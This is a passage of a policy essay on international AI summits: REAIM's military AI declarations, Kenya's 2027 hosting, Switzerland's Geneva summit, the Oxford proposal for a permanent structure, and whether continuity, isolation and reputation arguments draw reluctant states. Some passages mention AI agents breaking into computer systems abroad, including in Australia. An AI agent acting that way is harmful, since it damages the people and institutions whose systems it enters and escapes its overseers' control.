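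The number of endorsers at A Coruña rose after the summit, as it did in New Delhi. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45 countries, including Japan, Australia and Kenya, which were not among the first 35. Costa Rica was among the first 35 but is missing from the official list, for no obvious reason. Even with the later endorsements, only about half of the attending states endorsed the text, compared with over 60% in Seoul.

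Sources differ slightly on China's record at the two earlier summits. Waldersee writes that China endorsed neither text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) says China endorsed the first and refused the second. RSIS is more likely to be right, because Waldersee treats the two texts as one document.

### Why Washington and Beijing dropped out

The United States was once among REAIM's strongest supporters. At The Hague it also launched its own Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which other states could join. The Biden administration held one plenary meeting, in November 2024, and set up three working groups, but this work stopped when Trump took office. A good number of states had endorsed the Declaration, but the United States was its only sponsor, so a single election was enough to suspend it. REAIM also lost US support but found another host.

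The new administration rejected the whole approach. Its January 2026 military AI strategy called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In 2024 the United States had voted for a UN resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. In 2025 it voted against the next one, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour.

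China's refusal in Seoul was mainly over a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Yet two months later Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle with President Biden in Lima. Beijing was evidently more willing to accept the idea in a statement between two nuclear powers than from a conference of nearly a hundred states.

The A Coruña text dropped the nuclear passage, but this did not win back China, which still didn't sign. RSIS doubts that any nuclear-armed state wanted conditions on its arsenal, so the drafters may have dropped the passage to satisfy other nuclear-armed states as well as China.

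Many smaller states hesitated too. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The 20 principles at A Coruña covered human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

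Responding to the doubters, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, acknowledged that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since each was afraid to restrain itself while its adversaries did not. But he argued that the speed of Russian and Chinese progress also made responsible use more urgent. This is a fair point, and it may have helped persuade the 45 governments that signed. But it offers very little to the United States or China, since each fears the other.

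The AI summit in New Delhi opened eleven days after the A Coruña summit closed, and both powers signed its much vaguer text. The subjects are different, and armed forces are naturally sensitive about their weapons, but the contrast again suggests that specific obligations put governments off.

Britain endorsed the A Coruña text although the United States had not. This complicates the suspicion that it refused to sign in Paris a year earlier to avoid standing apart from Washington. However, the A Coruña text dealt with a subject that interested British security officials, and the forum attracted far less media attention.

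### Kenya steps in

REAIM seemed at risk of ending, as the cyberspace conferences had. The third summit, planned for late 2025, took place in February 2026 and closed with no sign of a fourth. Some participants expected it to be the last.

Kenya ended the uncertainty on 19 June 2026 by announcing that it would host the next summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Etyang (2026) notes in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* that Kenya will be the first African host. It had already co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened regional consultations in Africa. It therefore knew the other organisers and had some reason to want its earlier work to continue, which is perhaps why the offer came from Kenya rather than a newcomer.

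The REAIM summits had no annual rhythm before A Coruña, although Harjani writes that the delay to that summit disrupted one. Nineteen months passed between The Hague and Seoul, and 17 between Seoul and A Coruña. If Nairobi takes place on time, the gap will be 14 months, the shortest so far. REAIM's schedule is in better shape than its reputation suggests, but the number of signatures has fallen.

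Russia has never been part of REAIM because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. It calls REAIM "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). It used almost the same words about the nuclear summits in 2016, when it was invited. Its exclusion gives it a better argument this time, but an invitation would probably not have made it friendlier.

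The bigger question for Kenya is what purpose REAIM serves now that the UN has taken up military AI. The Dutch and Korean resolution led to a three-day UN exchange on the subject in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away and Russia's representative opposed any binding measures. China and most of the other states that attended supported a new UN process. In October the United States repeated that the UN was the wrong place for the discussion, while supporters of international rules looked ahead to Nairobi.

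This might make REAIM redundant, as the cyberspace conferences perhaps became. But Just Security observes that Washington has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role, so American officials may be able to return in Nairobi without a change of policy. Companies also attend, and many of those that build military AI are American.

Harjani thinks Kenya should stop treating a declaration as the main aim. He suggests working groups on particular problems, a permanent platform for talking to companies, and more help for regions that lack expertise. An expert commission funded by the Dutch government also recommended a permanent dialogue in 2025, but the states at A Coruña left it out of their text. Without a new declaration in Nairobi, there would be no embarrassing count of who refused to sign, but it would be harder to tell whether governments still support the idea of limits on military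 AI or only like to meet and talk about it. For the moment, the United States and China prefer to deal with each other on this, as Trump and Xi reportedly did in Shenzhen.

| Series | Sponsor | Absent power | Product | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | United States | Russia, in 2016 | National and joint pledges; weapons-grade uranium removed from 12 countries | Ended as planned; a contact group of officials took over |
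| Global Conference on Cyberspace, 2011–2017 | Britain at first, then each host | No boycott known to have ended it | Principles, chairs' statements and the GFCE | Lapsed without an announcement; the GFCE continues |
| REAIM, since 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Russia, not invited; the United States and China did not sign in 2026 | Three non-binding texts | Continues, with Nairobi due in April 2027 |

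## Geneva 2027 and the proposals for a permanent structure

Switzerland wants the Geneva summit to make the summit series more stable. In July 2026 Swiss officials called "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance a key priority, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). They do not seem to have explained what those processes would be, and the phrase could mean anything from a shared calendar to a permanent secretariat.

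### What Switzerland has settled

The Swiss government formally announced in June 2025 that it intended to host the summit, and told two ministries to start preparing with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Shortly before July 2026, its officials could still commit only to the second quarter of 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, then announced the exact dates, which gave other governments more than eleven months' notice.

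He announced two priorities at the same time: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Both are broad enough to include almost anything, and BAKOM says the government deliberately left room for new developments. In the months before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preparatory events called "Road to Geneva".

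Holding the summit back to back with AI for Good helps countries that cannot afford to send two delegations, since many officials and executives will be in Geneva anyway. Rösti called Geneva "the natural home for this work", NDTV reported. AI for Good is a UN event, but holding the summit in the same week gives the UN no say over it, so Washington has little reason to object.

The link with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, could matter more. President Parmelin called the Emirates "a partner for the Geneva Summit", according to the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that in September Rösti said he wants a joint declaration in Geneva that governments would develop further a year later, though he warned that he did not want to promise too much. If this works,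 the Emirates will take over unfinished work, as France did after the Seoul summit.

Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate for the summit, has to mobilise "high-level national and international stakeholders" and encourage initiatives that the summit could launch, according to the Swiss Federal Council. She led CERN from 2016 to 2025 and was the first person to do so for two full terms, which is good preparation for dealing with many governments at once. Unlike CERN's members, who had already agreed on the laboratory's purpose, the governments coming to Geneva have not agreed on what the summits are for.

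Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that the government has dropped the idea of a leaders' meeting to save money. Rösti himself presented the choice to invite AI ministers as a way to have "concrete" discussions, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Both explanations can be true. He also plans to invite representatives of all the previous host countries, who would bring some experience from earlier summits. However, a meeting without leaders attracts less attention, which hosts have used to get commitments from governments and companies.

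### No word yet from Washington or Beijing

As far as is known, by December 2026 Switzerland had not said whether it expected the United States or China to attend, and neither country had replied. This is not alarming six months ahead, because even in the final week before Bletchley, Sunak could not promise that Chinese officials would come.

Swiss ministers have sounded more agreeable to Washington as the summit has approached. In February, Parmelin said Geneva would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. By September, Rösti was calling for minimal regulation and for companies to set their own standards for trustworthy AI. He mainly wanted the summit to show AI companies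 that Switzerland is an attractive place for them.

There is no direct evidence that this is an effort to win over the Americans. Parmelin and Rösti may simply have different views, and Rösti has domestic reasons to court business. He also faces pressure from the cross-party group of Swiss MPs, which wants stricter rules, as Schurter (2026) reports in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

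Swiss diplomats have said more about how they will run the summit than about whom they will invite. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a statement he gave as a BAKOM ambassador, Schneider (2026) promised that the Swiss would be "only the facilitators". They would first look for areas where countries share a vision and want to make progress, and then work on practical steps. This should suit a sceptical power, which can keep a subject off the agenda by showing no interest in it. For the same reason, the method could easily leave out frontier risk again.

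Switzerland asked for advice on this problem. At the April workshop that ICT4Peace helped to run, Schneider told participants to think about likely opponents of an outcome as well as allies. According to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), participants concluded that willing countries could go ahead without the others on some subjects, but that progress on military AI depended on the major powers. The organisers also received 52 substantive written submissions. One urged Switzerland to engage China actively, on the grounds that a neutral host is credible only if it engages both Washington and Beijing. Several others recommended starting with subjects that have broad support and leaving the divisive ones for later.

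The advice is sensible, but it came mostly from Swiss companies, universities and civil society. People from NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services attended the workshop, but the list of participants includes nobody from a foreign government. The advice therefore gives little indication of what would bring the Americans or the Chinese to Geneva.

### The Oxford proposal

The fullest plan for the series comes from Velasco and colleagues, who wrote it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The 30 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Henry de Zoete, Britain's co-lead negotiator for the Seoul summit. They do not all agree with every recommendation.

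Their main recommendation is to keep the series focused on advanced AI, their term for frontier systems. They then set out five choices about how to run the summits.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosting | Regions take turns and countries in the region bid, with a decision two years ahead | Governments volunteer; hosts for 2027 and 2028 named in February 2026 |
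| Secretariat | The host with a small working group; a small team that stays from summit to summit; an independent secretariat | The small retained team, working with the host's own staff | No retained team known; neighbouring hosts help each other |
| Participants | The host invites; fixed members who meet set criteria; a core group plus guests; open to all | Two tracks: a core group on advanced AI and a wider group on AI in the public interest | The host invites |
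| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | A troika and a roadmap for several years, with the core group setting its own track's agenda | The host decides |
| Frequency | Yearly, with virtual meetings and working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting for the core group | Twelve months between Paris and New Delhi, then sixteen before Geneva |

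Velasco and colleagues want hosting to be predictable without forcing it on a country that is not ready. A fixed rotation could select an unready country, and open bidding tends to favour rich ones, so they propose combining bidding with rotation between regions. They also prefer neutral venues, a description that fits Geneva very well, because the major AI powers are more likely to attend.

Yet Switzerland probably could not host under the proposed rules, because only members of the core group could bid, and the suggested list of 15 countries and the EU omits it. The list also has no African or Latin American country, so the regional rotation would skip both. The membership rule is sensible, but it can exclude a useful volunteer. Letting any country bid would easily fix this.

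The core group would consist of countries that have strong AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the leading developers, many of the top experts or serious regulation. Proposed members include the United States, China, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries, and the host would choose its agenda.

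An independent secretariat would preserve the most institutional memory and could check whether governments and companies kept their promises, but somebody would have to fund and host it. The OECD already runs a secretariat for the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer a small team that maintains records and contacts and can grow later if governments want it to.

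The retained team is probably the most useful of the proposals. In Paris, it could at least have given the French organisers and the other delegations a list of the companies' Seoul commitments, though it could not have made France give those commitments time on the main stage.

The troika has the same limit. Its model is the Council of the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. The three AI summit hosts would share a roadmap, but each would keep the final say over its own summit's results. A host could still drop frontier risk, though doing so would be more awkward.

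Ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet between summits to review new scientific findings, check progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next summit. Velasco and colleagues also want regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes, but they warn against relying too heavily on the network because China might feel excluded.

### What has changed since it was written

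The proposal predates the Paris summit. In the version that went online as a preprint in January 2026, Paris is still "upcoming", and several of its assumptions no longer hold:

- Summits took place roughly every six months, so a yearly summit looked like a slower pace. The series now struggles to manage even that.
- The United States and Britain looked like committed members of the core group. Both refused to sign in Paris, and Washington now rejects global governance of AI altogether.
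- Advanced AI was supposed to remain the central subject. France and India both moved away from it.
- No other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a dialogue of their own, and the Security Council has held a briefing on frontier risks.
- The network of safety institutes looked like a natural technical partner. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, and the Americans seem to have stopped joining its joint tests.

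Velasco and colleagues anticipated some of this, warning that competing forums could draw political attention away from the summits and cause their focus to drift. They also wanted governments to name the next three hosts within six months. Governments named one at Paris and took another year to name two more.

These failures damage the case for the core group much more than the case for the retained team, because only the core group needs its most important members to want the job. The retained team also becomes more useful as the gaps between summits grow, since many of the officials who worked on New Delhi will have moved to other posts before Geneva opens. An interim meeting in late 2026 would also have let governments discuss that summer's attacks by AI agents instead of waiting until June.

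### How two tracks might work in Geneva

American officials have shown interest in cooperating on "real-world harms" while rejecting global standards, so the United States could plausibly tell Switzerland that it will discuss the security of frontier AI but will not sign a declaration meant for every country. If the summit had a single text, the headlines would then be about the missing American signature, as they were in Paris.

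With two tracks, the core group would agree on a narrow subject months in advance, perhaps how governments should warn each other when an AI agent breaks into systems abroad. Australia, which has already suffered such a break-in, would take part alongside the United States, and OpenAI could attend as an observer. In Geneva, the ministers would try to agree on contact points and on how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it. The United States could sign the result or, if it was unwilling to sign, accept an unsigned summary written by the chair.

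Switzerland would run the second track at the same time, for perhaps a hundred countries, on subjects such as AI in schools and hospitals. Velasco and colleagues advise governments to concentrate any political declaration on the first track, so there might be no universal text for the United States to reject. If Rösti still wanted his joint declaration to include everybody, the United States could decline to sign it and still take full part in the security talks.

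Bletchley worked in a similar way, except that China stayed outside the smaller group's agreement, while the Oxford plan puts China in the core group. American officials may not want Chinese officials to hear how a model's safeguards failed. They could discuss reporting rules with China present and share the technical details only with allies, but the summit would then need three groups.

Other countries would also have grounds to complain. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes and contributes to its tests, but it would have no seat in the core group, even though an AI agent can break into a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Sydney. Unless the rules made an exception for the host, Switzerland would pay for a meeting whose most important agenda it could not set.

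On balance, the split would still be worth trying if Washington made such an offer. A small agreement on incidents that includes the United States would do more for safety than another broad text without obligations. But the split would help only with a government that wants to talk and dislikes the format.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that keeping governments committed will matter more than "any specific institutional design", and that formal rules "could also deter participation" if countries feel too constrained. They think the loose format helped to win high-level support at first because each host could shape its summit to suit itself. These points are a serious objection to much of their own plan. The objection is strongest for the United States, since an administration that objects to global governance may see a steering committee and a secretariat as the beginnings of it.

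### Merge it, shrink it or make it official

Velasco and colleagues also consider opening the summits to every country, on the UN's model. They reject this because such a large group would find it harder to agree and would probably weaken the results. The UN dialogue held its first meeting after they wrote, so governments could now go further and merge the summits into it.

Merging the summits with the dialogue would remove the need for volunteer hosts and give small countries one meeting to prepare for instead of two, which in 2027 are less than seven weeks apart. But the United States has been much more hostile to the dialogue than to the summits, and the dialogue's own future is uncertain. A merger now would probably end American participation and could leave the summits with no body to organise them if the dialogue ended.

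Schneider argues against any single home for AI governance. He compares AI to engines, which are governed by thousands of technical, legal and social norms rather than by one institution. Those norms are more uniform for aircraft, which cross borders, than for cars. The comparison works well for AI in hospitals or banks, but less well for a frontier model that people can use everywhere on the day of its release, which is much more like an aircraft. Still, it supports Velasco and colleagues' modest recommendation that the summits and the UN coordinate their calendars and share information.

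Others would instead limit the discussion to a few leading AI countries, which could decide faster and speak more frankly. After Paris, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar suggestion, to handle the most dangerous risks through smaller channels, though he wanted these in addition to the summits. The smallest possible version already exists in the talks between Washington and Beijing. A slightly larger group would add countries with testing expertise, such as Britain, but everyone else would have to live with its decisions. Parmelin's appeal to smaller nations was a protest against that. Countries like Switzerland would also seem to have little reason to keep paying for summits if the important discussions took place in a group they could not join.

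The remaining proposal is to make the series official. Several people who wrote to the Swiss organisers wanted a standing platform in Geneva or some other permanent mechanism. GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation recommend at least a way to track what governments do after the summit, and they want Switzerland to set it up before the summit. The timing matters because a host's staff and budget tend to disappear once the summit ends.

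A full secretariat in Geneva would need money from several governments and probably a formal agreement between them, another text that sceptical governments could refuse to sign. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could set up a much smaller body by themselves, with a few officials who keep a public list of promises and report on it in 2028. No other government would have to sign anything, and the United States and China could use the body's work or ignore it.

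## Do appeals to continuity, isolation and reputation work?

A permanent staff would help the next host, but it would not give a reluctant government a reason to come. To persuade such governments, hosts have mostly appealed to continuity, isolation and reputation, often all at once. Each argument depends on different conditions, and one that persuades a small country may have no effect on the United States.

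### What talks achieve without an agreement

The best defence of an unproductive forum comes from the American strategist Fred Iklé. His *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) lists five aims that governments pursue in negotiations. One of them, "side-effects", is unrelated to reaching an agreement and includes staying in contact, gathering intelligence about the other side and making propaganda. If these benefits are large enough, a meeting is worth attending even when it produces no agreed text.

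The AI summits offer governments plenty of reasons to attend that don't depend on reaching agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three purposes of the series: sharing evidence, giving governments a "hook" for their announcements, and harmonising rules and making agreements. Only the third requires governments to agree. Vance met European leaders in Paris and Kratsios promoted American exports in New Delhi, neither of which required a declaration.

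The continuity argument is persuasive only if a break would destroy something that governments will want later and cannot easily replace. About half of the states that leave international organisations come back, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1983, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and will leave for a third time at the end of December 2026. The prospect of return is a good reason for the other members to keep an organisation open. It is less persuasive to a government that is thinking of leaving, which can see that the United States stayed away for twenty years and still got back in.

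Hosts may also warn that the forum will die without the reluctant state. That is usually an exaggeration. The two researchers counted one death of an organisation for every six withdrawals in an early draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, but they doubted that a single departure was normally the cause, because the remaining members can often adapt. They were still sceptical of a general link in the published article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024)

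China's return in Paris fits the continuity argument best. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not sign in Seoul but did not rule out taking part again. If the summits had stopped after Seoul, someone would have had to start a new forum and argue again about whether to invite China.

The official talks between Washington and Beijing fit the continuity argument worst. They stopped after one meeting in May 2024, the kind of break the argument warns about. Yet once the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume, their trade teams were discussing AI within four months. The lost contacts mattered much less than whether the leaders wanted to talk. The gap may still have done some harm, since officials who had kept meeting might by now have written the missing instructions for the incident channel.

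### Talking to avoid acting

Some governments hold talks to avoid taking other action. In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min builds on Iklé's discussion of the side effects of negotiation, which he finds rather cursory. Min calls negotiations "insincere" when a party uses them mainly for their side effects, such as gaining time or shifting the blame for a conflict.

One of his Cold War examples is a worrying parallel to a summit series. In the 1970s several NATO countries wanted to cut their conventional forces. The United States opposed this and proposed that NATO negotiate reductions with the Soviet bloc instead. Washington and Moscow both encouraged the talks but intended them to make little progress. The talks went on for many years without success, and the NATO countries largely kept up their military spending, as Washington had wanted.

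A government that would rather not regulate its AI companies could use the summits in the same way, by telling critics that it is waiting for an international agreement. Drexel raises a similar suspicion, that China might have come to Bletchley partly to buy time. Ford and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, complain more broadly that statesmen care far more about negotiating arms control agreements than about enforcing the ones they have. They quote Iklé, who warned in 1961 that arms control could fail over what to do after someone detects a violation.

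This objection makes the continuity argument much weaker when a summit, like the one in New Delhi, gives governments no work to do before the next one, because it is then hard to tell which governments are stalling. It does not prove that talks are useless, since a government that stalls at a summit might have done nothing without one either.

### When absence means losing influence

The isolation argument is strongest when a forum's rules will affect the absent country anyway. Suppose fifty governments agree on how to test AI models and refuse to buy any model that fails. Companies from a country that stayed away would still have to pass the tests to sell to those governments, and their own government would have had no say in what the tests measure. But if the fifty governments don't apply the rules, the absent country loses nothing by staying away.

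The absent country must also lack a good alternative. Negotiation scholars call the best result a party can expect without a deal its "reversion outcome". In Min's example, an artist who wants at least $500 for a painting turns down $750 because they expect to find a buyer at $1,000. If no other buyer appears, the artist will take $500 or even less.

The United States and China both have alternatives to the summits. The United States has the G7, Pax Silica and its direct talks with China. China's Global AI Governance Initiative has drawn around 40 states to its workshops, and a related group on helping countries build AI capacity has attracted about 100, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

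The American record on other organisations suggests that the argument would work if the United States had a privileged position to protect. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that it did not plan to leave the UN as a whole, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. It mostly chose smaller bodies in which it had less influence. The AI summits give nobody a veto or extra votes, so the United States has no such position there.

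Concern about a rival's influence can also bring a major power back. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly to help set global standards instead of leaving that to China. In this case the isolation argument worked on a superpower, but only after a change of president.

Of the AI forums, the network of safety institutes fits the argument best, because its members write testing methods that other evaluators may adopt. The United States has remained a member.

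Paris fits worst, since the signatories wrote no rules for the United States to lose influence over.

European politicians still use the isolation argument against Washington. After the US government announced its exit from the UN's climate framework, Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, said the country was "alone with its stance on climate change", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. He added that other countries had formed new alliances on carbon markets and other matters. This is better than a general warning about isolation because he pointed to rules that were taking shape without the Americans. But Washington had already decided to leave, so his argument could do little to change that.

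The US withdrawals also include the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an informal body that grew out of the cyberspace conferences. According to The Nation (2026), bilateral diplomacy can sometimes replace such forums but is inefficient and prone to misunderstandings. That criticism is probably right for cyber security, where an attack can come through almost any country, but it is less obviously right for frontier AI, because so few governments have jurisdiction over the leading developers.

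Smaller countries have fewer alternatives and should be easier to persuade, unless they are more afraid of isolation from Washington than from a summit.

### What leaving costs a state's reputation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives for states leaving international organisations and added evidence from the organisations' own archives. Their dataset covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, and records 488 exits since 1914. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. States have withdrawn only three or four times a year on average, and the rate has not risen recently.

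The researchers then looked at what happened to the states that left. They link withdrawal to three penalties in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025):

- Analysts rate the country as a greater political risk, and investors lose confidence in it.
- It is less likely to win election to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.
- Other states become less likely to sign new treaties with it.

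But the material losses were limited on average, at least for economic organisations, the type tested. States choose which organisations to leave, can often find substitutes and sometimes gain from leaving.

In a summary of their book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they suggest that these penalties act as a loose form of enforcement for organisations that cannot punish members directly. The penalties probably have less effect on the powers that are sceptical of AI summits. The United States, China and Britain have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so they cannot lose an election to it. Investors also have many other reasons to put money into the American or Chinese AI industry.

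A correlation between leaving and losing trust could also have another cause. A country might elect a nationalist government that both leaves organisations and puts off potential partners. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tried to deal with this using difference-in-differences on the multilateral treaties registered with the UN. He looked at how often other states ratified agreements with a country before and after it withdrew from a treaty, and compared the change among its former treaty partners with the change among states that had never belonged to that treaty. If all states had become warier of the country, both groups would have ratified fewer agreements with it.

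Schmidt found that after a country withdrew, its former partners ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with it, while other states showed no significant change. The country's own behaviour did not explain the drop. The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention, and it spread to other subjects when the withdrawal had greater material consequences.

Schmidt concludes that governments learn from their own dealings with a country rather than from its general reputation. For a summit host, "you will damage our relationship" is therefore likely to be a better argument than "the world will trust you less".

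New Delhi fits this version best because China and the United States both had reasons to avoid offending India, whatever they thought of the summit.

The reputation argument fits Britain worst. Campaigners warned that refusing to sign the Paris statement could damage Britain's credibility on AI safety, but ten months later it became the coordinator of the network of safety institutes, most of whose members had signed. The governments that knew British work on AI best evidently still trusted it.

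### From leaving a treaty to skipping a summit

Staying away from a summit is a much smaller act than leaving an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted only bodies with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so the AI summits would not have qualified. In Schmidt's explanation, the damage comes from breaking a commitment, and a government that skips Geneva breaks none. It can also return at the next summit without applying, facing a vote or settling unpaid dues.

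The finding on public attention partly offsets this. Many withdrawals from minor treaties go unnoticed, while hundreds of journalists wait to report who has refused to sign a summit declaration. A government that negotiates a text for months and then rejects it may also annoy its partners more than one that never took part. Still, Schmidt's 7–8% is better read as a rough upper limit on the penalty for skipping a summit than as an estimate.

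The research on why states withdraw from international organisations carries over best. States that withdraw have often moved away from the other members' preferred policies, and many leave as a last attempt to get the organisation to change. The United States differs from most governments on global AI rules in the same way, and warning it about its reputation does not reduce that disagreement.

### The choice to attend, with invented numbers

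A government's decision can be written as a comparison. It should attend if:

*side benefits + (chance of a useful result × value of that result) + cost of absence > cost of attending + cost of lending the forum legitimacy*

Attending a summit spares a government the harm of being absent, so that harm counts as a reason to go. Hosts who appeal to isolation or reputation try to make it look larger, while those who appeal to continuity mostly emphasise the side benefits of attending and the chance of a result at a later meeting.

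Suppose three countries, Northland, Midland and Southland, are deciding whether to attend a summit alongside one large power. The numbers here are invented. Each country sees a 0.2 chance of a result worth 20 points, which gives an expected benefit of 4 points. Each counts 3 points against attending for the money and ministers' time it takes, and another 4 for the legitimacy it lends, so total benefits have to exceed 7 points. The countries differ only in their side benefits.

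The penalty for staying away depends on who else attends. It is 5 points if everyone else does, because an absence is then conspicuous and the forum's decisions carry weight. It falls to 2 if the large power stays away, and to 0.5 if another country then drops out too. The table gives the total for the left side in each situation.

| Country | Side benefits | Everyone else attends | Large power absent | Large power and Southland absent |
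|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 4 | 13 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Midland | 2 | 11 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Southland | 0 | 9 | 6 | – |

With the large power present, all three countries attend. Without it, Southland's total falls below 7 and it stays at home. Midland would still attend if Southland did, but Southland's absence brings Midland's total below 7 too, so only Northland attends. The host could keep Midland by offering it one more point of side benefits, perhaps a bilateral meeting or a place in a working group, which would raise its total to 7.5.

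One state's departure sometimes leads others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states followed over the next five years, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that most withdrawals involve one state and one grievance, and that when several states leave, they may simply share a complaint. Departures by economically or politically powerful states are more likely to prompt others. Even so, other states did not follow Russia in boycotting the last nuclear security summit.

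A state's absence can also improve the chance of a result, because the state that leaves is often the one that disagreed most. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest this may have happened with the pandemic treaty, which the remaining members of the World Health Organization agreed on without the United States. In the invented example, a rise in the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 2 points to each total, so Southland would have 8 and attend after all.

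This only helps if the result is still worth having. A pandemic treaty without the United States covers most places where an outbreak could start, but a frontier AI agreement without it would miss most of the leading developers. If the value of the result fell from 20 to 15, Southland's total would be 6.5 and it would stay at home again.

Some politicians win votes by rejecting international organisations, so the comparison oversimplifies when it treats absence as harmful to those who stay away. A host who draws more attention to these politicians' absence only helps them.

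### The case for staying away

Sceptics can fairly say that a state that attends a summit adds weight to texts it may later oppose, because hosts cite the number of governments present as evidence that the forum deserves to be heard. If the forum is heading towards bad rules, such as a testing standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet, a state that attended earlier will appear to have changed its mind when it refuses them. A government that considers global AI rules wrong in principle has good reason to object early.

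Meeting a rival carries its own risks. Min found that warring states did not negotiate on about 83% of days, partly, he argues, because they feared that offering to talk would look weak and encourage the enemy. Leaders also worry about seeming to approve of an opponent they have condemned. The stakes at summits are much lower, but Truss's attack on Sunak for inviting China and Vance's warning against working with authoritarian governments followed the same reasoning.

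Leaving an organisation, or threatening to, can also win a state better terms. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He negotiated lower costs and withdrew the threat before it took effect. In 1959 Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave the International Whaling Commission after it adjusted its policies. The Netherlands left that year and returned in 1962, after further reforms. By some calculations, states never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, which makes sense if many of the threats are meant as bargaining.

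The US refusal in Paris looks like the same tactic, whether or not the US intended it. India's declaration a year later left out the two adjectives the US had reportedly disliked, and it also didn't mention the UN.

States that leave an institution, or threaten to, often fail to change it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that departures alone rarely lead to deep reform, and that if a state threatens to leave too often, others stop believing it. Japan left the whaling commission in 2018 after many failed attempts to change the commission's ban on whaling.

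Withdrawal also works differently at a summit. Most organisations require six months to a year of notice before a member leaves, which gives the other members time to make an offer. A minister who does not turn up in Geneva in June leaves no time to bargain. A government that wants better terms should state its conditions while officials are still drafting the text, and the host should ask for them then.

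### Persuasion by dilution

A host that cannot make absence more damaging can make attendance more attractive by asking governments for less. With a vague text in the invented example, Southland might lose only 0.5 points by lending the summit legitimacy, instead of 4. Governments would also find the text easier to agree on, so the chance of success might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. But if the value of the result fell from 20 to 2, its expected value would drop from 4 to 1.8. If everyone else attended, Southland would be 3.3 points better off by attending, up from 2, even though the summit would be expected to achieve less than half as much. The host might mistake the higher attendance for progress.

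Of the two forms of dilution, weakening a text does more harm than widening an agenda, because it removes the promise. A wider agenda takes time and attention, but a session on farming does not stop other people from discussing how to test models. Singh and Cuéllar's defence of New Delhi is a good argument for widening an agenda, but not for weakening a text.

Hosts also cannot be sure that concessions will win a signature. China did not sign the Seoul text, even though the agenda was wider, or the A Coruña text on military AI, even though it lacked the nuclear passage. Even in New Delhi, the softer wording may not have been decisive.

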